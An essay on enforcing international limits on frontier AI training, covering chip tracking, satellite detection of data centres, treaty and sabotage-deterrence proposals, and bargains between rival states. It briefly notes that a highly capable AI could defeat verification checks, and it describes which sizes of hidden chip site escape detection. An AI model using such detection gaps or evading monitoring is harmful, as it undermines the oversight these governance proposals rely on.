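Even the Montreal Protocol was violated. In 2018 scientists reported that one CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and a year later a team traced about half of the new emissions to eastern China. The team could do this without entering a Chinese factory because measuring stations in South Korea and Japan sampled the air. The emissions then fell. This method would not work for AI training, which leaves nothing in the air for a foreign station to measure.

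Of the three, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives the most reason to doubt that shared values are enough. Its members agreed that using disease as a weapon would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. But the treaty provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

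Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its biological weapons, but without inspections it had no good way to prove this.

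These three cases don't fairly test inspections, because missiles are much easier to count than germs. A laboratory can use much the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. When governments tried to add inspections to the convention, the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. So the important question for an AI treaty is whether inspectors could count what it restricts, as they can with missiles, or would find the same equipment used for both permitted and banned work, as in biology.

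### What inspectors could check

Like missiles, the strongest AI models depend on physical equipment that inspectors can check. Developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Proposals usually limit the total number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). That number is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

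*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals for verifying and enforcing AI safety agreements. At a known data centre, inspectors could watch the chips through tamper-proof cameras and measure the power they use and the data they exchange. They could also rerun part of a developer's declared training to check whether they get the same result. If they still had doubts, they could cut off the electricity, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a reliable last resort.

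New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and only three companies make the fast memory these processors need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Tracking may get harder as China builds its own chip industry, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

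Finding chips that are already hidden is much harder. In one test, a program that searched for data centres in satellite images found every one that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need, but missed all four that used less. A site with 10,000 chips needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size, but the equipment for 1,000 chips could pass for a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

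How much this matters depends on the limit. The table assumes that each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum. The last column gives Koopmanschap and Barten's view of sites that nobody has tried to disguise.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Could others find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | Yes |
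| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 79 years | With difficulty |
| 100 | 10 months | 790 years | Hardly ever |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which two of the eight proposals use, would be fairly easy to enforce because a site too small to notice would take decades to exceed it. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent much more of the dangerous training, but someone with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it in a month.

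Disguised data centres make both limits harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Whistleblowers and spies might find some of these, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, but that programme had been running for over 15 years before a senior scientist defected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding rogue data centres later.

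### Auditing, halting or threatening sabotage

Even with perfect inspections, governments would have to decide what to forbid and how to respond to violations. Three proposals from 2025 differ widely on these questions.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, under which developers could continue past a certain amount of training if auditors were satisfied. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make the developer pause. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each customer used. The treaty would have no exemption for an international laboratory, and it would need both the United States and China to join.

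Much would depend on the auditors' tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's institute has said its evaluations can't certify that a system is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti says that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, it may answer questions about viruses correctly and still be unable to help a beginner make one. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same results called for a pause. Other critics doubt that rival governments could negotiate any treaty soon, and would rather build on the existing patchwork of voluntary standards and institutions.

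The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks auditing frontier models would be too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make very advanced AI safe. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the higher limit.

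Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so this rule would close the loophole if inspectors could find the chips. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and the halt could last for decades. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against violators, but could then disrupt their projects by other means.

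Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, hurt investors and end the United States' lead. Some critics think a shorter pause could be enough, because AI could soon do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that there may be no AI that is both safe to use and capable of solving the problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for arguing much less fully in their book for a treaty, and for having one now, than for the danger itself. That seems fair, because someone could accept that superintelligence would be deadly and still think that a treaty would fail or would drive development into hidden sites.

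The third approach doesn't need a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major powers may soon deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation likely to arise, not calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents, such as American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

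Sabotage could deter a state that isn't much afraid of AI. Suppose one of the two selfish states described earlier puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent. It expects 7.8 from racing alone and 4 from joint restraint, so it races. If it would get only 2 when its rival wrecks the project, racing is worth 7.8 − 5.8 × *s*, where *s* is the chance of successful sabotage. Holding back becomes the better choice once *s* is above about 66 percent.

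*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the threat works only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it. Deterrence therefore needs much of the same information as a treaty, but without inspectors to collect it. A state couldn't sabotage a rival's hidden chips if it couldn't find them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that AI could make projects very hard to infiltrate or hack, leaving only the threat of missiles, which they think would be dangerously unstable. A government might also mistake an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project and start a war over it. MAIM may be better than an unrestrained race, but its supporters would have good reason to want agreed inspections too.

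### Cheaper training

All three approaches get harder to maintain as training takes less computation. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have been cutting the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, even without better chips, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Its site would go from being easy to see on a satellite image to looking like a supermarket.

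Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed sevenfold. Another jump like that could make a treaty's limit obsolete before governments could meet to change it. New methods may also let developers spread one training run over many small sites, or use ordinary consumer hardware.

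MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research on better training methods too. Its supporters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and inspectors could interview them. But research, like biological weapons, is easier to hide than missiles or chips, because a researcher can work out an idea at home and tell nobody. There will also be fewer people to interview as AI does more of the research. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to design checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

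This doesn't make monitoring pointless, since even a few years could be valuable if researchers used them to make AI safer. But it does favour starting early, because every year of delay adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for those that already existed when the agreement began.

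### Powers that could be abused

Governments could use the power to shut down any data centre against companies they disliked, and they could use a register of AI researchers to intimidate the people on it. Inspectors can also be spies. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to listen in on the Iraqi military. A Chinese official who remembered this might reasonably suspect that inspectors wanted to copy China's models.

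Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the inspectors' authority to narrow purposes, sharing it among several countries and making its use transparent. Technical methods could also help, for instance by letting a developer prove how long a training run was without revealing the model.

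Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon and people could control it. Someone who doubts either will see more danger in the new powers. These powers are still much narrower than the surveillance of individuals that Bostrom describes, because they apply to thousands of buildings rather than billions of people. That advantage would disappear if people could train a dangerous AI on a home computer. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think doing so would be wrong.

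Countries outside the leading pair also face a danger. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would run an executive council that could later admit others, and its members could take action against states that had never signed. The two superpowers would have to accept the same limits themselves, but they would also decide when to lift them, so a middle-sized country might see little difference between this arrangement and two superpowers protecting their lead.

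### Who wants a treaty

Inspections and penalties can replace trust, but the United States and China would first have to want them. Nobody can impose a treaty on the two countries the way the researchers imposed the vote that saved the common pool. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

Since then, more governments have asked for binding rules. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The Paris Call that followed in November is much weaker. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory governments, including Britain and Japan, though news reports counted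 six.

The Paris text sets no common limit on training or capabilities that a company could be caught breaking, and it contains no deadlines or penalties. Companies promise to follow the standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". They also promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training, but the text doesn't say what would oblige them to shut one down.

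*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks enforcement power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with everything in the text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. A defender could answer that a stricter treaty would need common test formats and a shared way of classifying incidents anyway. MIRI's own plan begins with transparency and confidence-building, and the incident channel between the United States and China could be a similar step. But these steps lead to a treaty only if governments choose to go further. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may act only after AI has done concrete harm, so they want companies to start reporting incidents now.

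Trade measures could help bring in reluctant countries. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries that enforce common AI standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The Venice scientists also suggested making access to markets conditional on compliance. Such measures could work well on a country that depends on American or Chinese chips and models. They would put much less pressure on the United States or China, which would lose a smaller share of what they need. Without them, the other members would also have little to withhold.

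The Montreal Protocol had another provision that might be useful with the two great powers. It took effect only after at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so the first to sign didn't have to worry about giving them up alone. An AI treaty could require both the United States and China to ratify before it bound either of them. That would help if each was holding back only because it feared the other would stay out. A government that wanted to race whatever its rival did would still not ratify.

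## Bargains that let different values coexist

A government that wants to race regardless of what its rival does might still stop for a good enough offer. The parties to such a deal don't have to want the same things, and it often helps if they don't, because each can trade something it cares little about for something it cares about a lot.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat because it's convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for the deal.

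People on opposite sides of an issue can also trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then see the two original gifts as equivalent to a single $500 gift to their own side, while the deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam. They should both accept if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign.

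Such trades are rare but do happen. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states with supporters of Al Gore in safe states so they could swap votes. A site for cancelling out opposing political donations appeared before the 2012 election but closed before anybody could use it, apparently for legal reasons.

Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust both that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal. In an AI agreement, inspectors could check whether a developer has paused. They could do much less to establish whether it would have paused anyway, as in the earlier example of a company that passes off a chip shortage as restraint.

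### Dividing the gains

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner shape the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, including the suffering in it. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if their chances are equal, the expected value of the race is 50 for each.

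They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik supposes each side would value this at about 60, so both would get that for certain instead of a gamble worth 50, and neither would have to change its mind about nature.

What they should agree on is less obvious if the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. Tomasik assumes that when the welfarists get *A*, the most the ecologists can get is *E* = 100 − *A*²/100. The welfarists' first 20 points would take only 4 from the ecologists, because the welfarists can begin with the concessions that matter least to the other side. Neither side will accept less than it expects from racing, which is 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists.

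Many deals satisfy both conditions. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the one that maximises the two sides' gains multiplied together, which here means (*A* − 20) × (*E* − 80):

| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Gains multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 94.2 | 57 |
| 28 | 92.2 | 97 |
| 34 | 88.4 | 118 |
| 40 | 84.0 | 80 |
| 44 | 80.6 | 15 |

The exact maximum is at about 33 for the welfarists and 89 for the ecologists. Nash showed that only this rule meets a few reasonable-sounding conditions, such as equal gains for two parties in identical positions. But real negotiators don't have to follow it. Tomasik points out that any deal in the table could hold once one side insists on it, since the other side can then only accept it or ruin the compromise.

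The stronger side gets more of what it wants, which Tomasik dislikes but considers unavoidable. The prospect of a bargain could therefore intensify a race before the bargain eases it. If the welfarists raised their chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent, the same formula would give them about 61 instead of 33. An AI developer that expected to negotiate a halt might similarly speed up first to get better terms.

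Some parties have nothing to gain from a compromise. Suppose a party wants to turn all matter into one enormous happy brain, and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half the matter would be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so this party would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half.

Parties with similar values may have less to trade. In a Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who care most about worship, but of different gods, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Either believer could strike a useful deal with the environmentalist, but the two believers can't easily find an activity that worships both gods. However, someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom might happily share a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

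### A thousand times as much to share

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that AI could make compromise much more attractive by making everybody far richer. If total resources grew by only half, a party left with 10 percent of the total would be worse off than before, but if they grew a thousandfold, the same share would make it much better off. Drexler concludes that getting a substantial share would then matter much more than getting the largest one.

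Drexler measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. This seems to support the argument, but on its own it doesn't. Suppose two parties each hold half of everything and one of them considers a fight that would leave it with either 90 or 10 percent. The natural logarithms of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are −0.11, −0.69 and −2.30. If *p* is the chance of winning, fighting is better than an even split when

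−0.11 × *p* − 2.30 × (1 − *p*) > −0.69

which means that *p* has to be above 1.61/2.20, or 73 percent. If the total then grows a thousandfold, all three outcomes become a thousand times larger. That adds 6.91, the logarithm of 1,000, to each of them, and the required chance is still 73 percent.

Growth changes the answer if the loser of a fight would miss out on it. Count today's total as 1, so that each party now has 0.5. After thousandfold growth an even split gives each of them 500, and winning a fight gives 900. If losing means staying at 0.5, an even split is 1,000 times better than losing, and winning is 1,800 times better. The logarithms of these numbers are 6.91 and 7.50, so the required chance is 6.91/7.50, or about 92 percent. The same calculation gives these results for other amounts of growth:

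| Growth in the total | Chance needed if the loser gets 10 percent | Chance needed if the loser stays at today's holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 73% | 41% |
| 10 times | 73% | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 73% | 92% |
| 1 million times | 73% | 96% |

So with logarithmic utility, abundance discourages a fight only if the fight puts that abundance at risk. Drexler thinks it would. He argued in a 2018 talk on the same idea that trying to grab everything creates conflict, which makes the attempt a bad bet overall. That is plausible for a war between nuclear powers, but less clear for a company or state that expects to win quickly and leave its rivals with a small but comfortable share.

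In a note to the later essay, Drexler concedes that logarithmic utility isn't realistic over such large changes. It implies that someone living on $100,000 a year should care as much about getting $200 million instead of $100 million as about doubling their present income, but most people would care far more about doubling their income. This helps the argument, because if people judge huge gains relative to what they have now, the difference between 10 and 90 percent of an enormous total may seem too small to justify even a modest risk.

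But Drexler adds that this works only if people treat the whole change as a single decision. If the economy grew by half every few years and people got used to each new level, they might keep facing the choice in the first row of the table, where a party needs only a 41 percent chance of winning to prefer a fight.

### Paying for restraint

Governments could also use the gains from AI to reward one another for slowing down. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three things that the leading countries could share: the chips and expertise needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. The leading countries could offer access only to countries that adopt common safety standards. Sharing might also ease a race, because the countries that fell behind would lose less.

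A payment could work between the two selfish states described earlier. One thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent, so it expects 7.8 from racing alone and only 4 from joint restraint. The other thinks the risk is 10 percent and expects −7.75 if both race. If the worried state pays the optimistic state 4 to hold back, the optimistic state gets 8 and the worried state gets 0. Both do better than by racing, though they still disagree about the danger.

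The two states could also agree to share the prize. Suppose both put the risk at 10 percent and the winner of a race has to give the loser 3 points, so that winning is worth 7 instead of 10 and losing is worth −2 instead of −5. Each state would then have to be only 34 percent sure that the other was holding back, down from 57 percent.

A bargain would have to offer the recipient something it can't get anyway. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open models, and that the price of using advanced ones is falling fast. A government that expects an open model to match the best closed ones within months won't give up much for access to the closed ones. Sharing access could also spread harmful abilities or make poorer countries dependent on the supplier.

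*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Cheap medicines or supervised access to an American model would barely change the balance of power between countries. Such benefits might persuade an ally to adopt safety rules, but they probably wouldn't persuade China to give up its most advanced AI projects. For that, the United States might have to offer technology that strengthens China's defences, or a say in how the best American systems are used.

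Governments have tried paying for restraint before. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two civilian reactors in return for freezing its plutonium production. The freeze lasted about eight years, but nobody ever finished the reactors, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Payment can also reward bad behaviour. Ord worries that somebody might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop, and a government could start a reckless AI project for the same reason.

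### Goods that everyone values a little

The deals so far rely on differences between the parties, whereas Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* is about how people could act on a value they share only weakly. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

In Forethought's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000 and a galaxy devoted to the common good at 1. If they all choose copies, each gets 1,000, but if they all choose the common good, each gets a million, because everyone values all million galaxies.

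This deal would make even very selfish people a thousand times better off by their own standards, though it wouldn't be worth making among fewer than 1,000 people. But anyone who broke it while the others kept it would get 1,000,999, so the million participants face a prisoner's dilemma. Forethought finds this surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even if superintelligent AI handles the negotiations. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the common good, so that nobody could ask them to pay for it. Forethought therefore prefers a government that taxes everyone and spends the money on what they vote for, with power spread widely.

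The argument depends on how people would spend vast wealth. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes and don't give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If they keep doing this, a deal that makes the common good a million times cheaper won't lead them to spend a larger share on it.

Some people would also rather make a deal with their own group. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar spent on the nation a hundred times as much as one spent on humanity. A deal with a billion fellow nationalists would then be worth ten times as much to that person as a deal with all ten billion people. A common good for humanity has to compete with goods for smaller groups, although preventing extinction also protects every nation.

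### AI agents that bargain for people

Most possible bargains never happen because it takes too much effort to find the right people, settle terms and check that everyone keeps to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took no effort, a polluter and its neighbours could reach a deal without regulation. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, hopes that AI agents will make bargaining nearly effortless. A family whose child has asthma could have an agent that charges diesel trucks for using their street, and each truck's agent would pay or take another route. Ten thousand residents could instantly join together to demand compensation from a factory.

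AI agents can already handle simple deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then haggled for them without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trials, some people had a stronger model than others, and a broken bicycle that sold for $38 with the weaker model sold for $65 with the stronger one. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them, so those with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their worse terms. If the same is true of treaties, a government with a slightly weaker AI would be unwise to let it negotiate with a rival's.

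Even clever agents need institutions. Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan gave several AI agents one good each and had each agent look for a different one. In groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half of the agents got what they wanted through barter. A central planner helped only slightly, and the agents could issue IOUs but never turned them into money. When the experimenters set up an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted.

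Autonomous agents might also help people keep their word. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes public goods experiments in which people cooperated more when an agent played for them, apparently because they could no longer change their decisions in response to others.

Krier accepts that bargaining has limits. Somebody first has to decide whether factories have a right to pollute or residents have a right to clean air, and poor residents may sell their rights cheaply because they need the cash. A ruler can break a contract if nobody is strong enough to enforce it. And no price will satisfy someone who wants to release a deadly virus, so Krier relies on the police to stop such people.

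### When nothing on offer is enough

A party that cares about rank rather than wealth also gains little from growth. AI could make every country a thousand times richer, but only one of them could be the most powerful. Drexler thinks great wealth would make unequal status easier to bear, but admits that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Drexler also thinks countries could defend themselves securely even against much richer ones, which would make the richer ones less frightening, but says the idea needs further study.

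In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Nora Ammann offers a gentler view of inequality. If Alice has twice as much as Bob and both double their wealth every year, Bob always reaches Alice's level of wealth a year later. That may console Bob if he wants a house, but it would not console a government that feared an attack, because a year's lead in AI could be decisive.

People also have sacred values, which they refuse to exchange for money. According to Tomasik, offering money can make them even less willing to compromise, in disputes over nuclear programmes as well as holy lands. The state in the earlier example, which limits AI because of its faith, would probably be insulted by an offer of cheap chips for joining a superintelligence project. But it might still negotiate over something like access to a shrine, because people are more willing to give way on one sacred value in return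 for another.

Groups with no power have nothing to offer in a bargain. In Tomasik's example, welfarists with a 5 percent chance of winning would still get about 15 points from the Nash solution, because the ecologists give up so little by granting the welfarists' most important requests. With no chance of winning, the welfarists would get nothing. Animals, future generations and many poor countries are in roughly this position, so they depend on somebody with power caring about them. A bargain between others could even leave them worse off. For example, the United States and China might agree on terms that suit them both and leave everyone else to bear the risks.

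### Threats and promises

Deals can also go wrong when one party knows what another dreads. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he pays her. Unlike an ordinary offer, the threat leaves Bob worse off than if Alice didn't exist.

Tomasik's model shows how much a threat can change a bargain. If both sides are equally likely to win the race, the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists 63. Suppose the ecologists credibly threaten to breed animals in misery if the talks fail, which lowers what the welfarists expect without a deal from 50 to 20. The solution then gives the welfarists 48 and the ecologists 77. The welfarists would still sign, but they'd be worse off than if the two sides had raced without threats.

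Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with good values will be especially easy to exploit, since they are less likely to make threats themselves. If people carry out even a few threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that trade does, particularly if suffering takes fewer resources to create than happiness. A law against extortion would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everybody would accept one or that it would last.

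Even an offer made in good faith may be worthless if nobody can enforce it later. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. A promise to share the wealth from superintelligence could fail in the same way. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests small, reversible steps, such as China halting some of its AI projects but not dismantling them until it sees the United States deliver. It also suggests putting valuable assets in escrow, but says such methods may stop working once one side is close to a decisive advantage.

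Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the future is before anyone has started to spread through space, and the same reasoning applies to AI. Each side has a reason to agree to share while it might still lose, but not once it has won. An early deal would still have to bind the eventual winner. The United States could make its promise more believable by giving China some control over the most advanced American systems before China gave up its own, but Washington would probably find that much harder to accept than paying China a lot of money.
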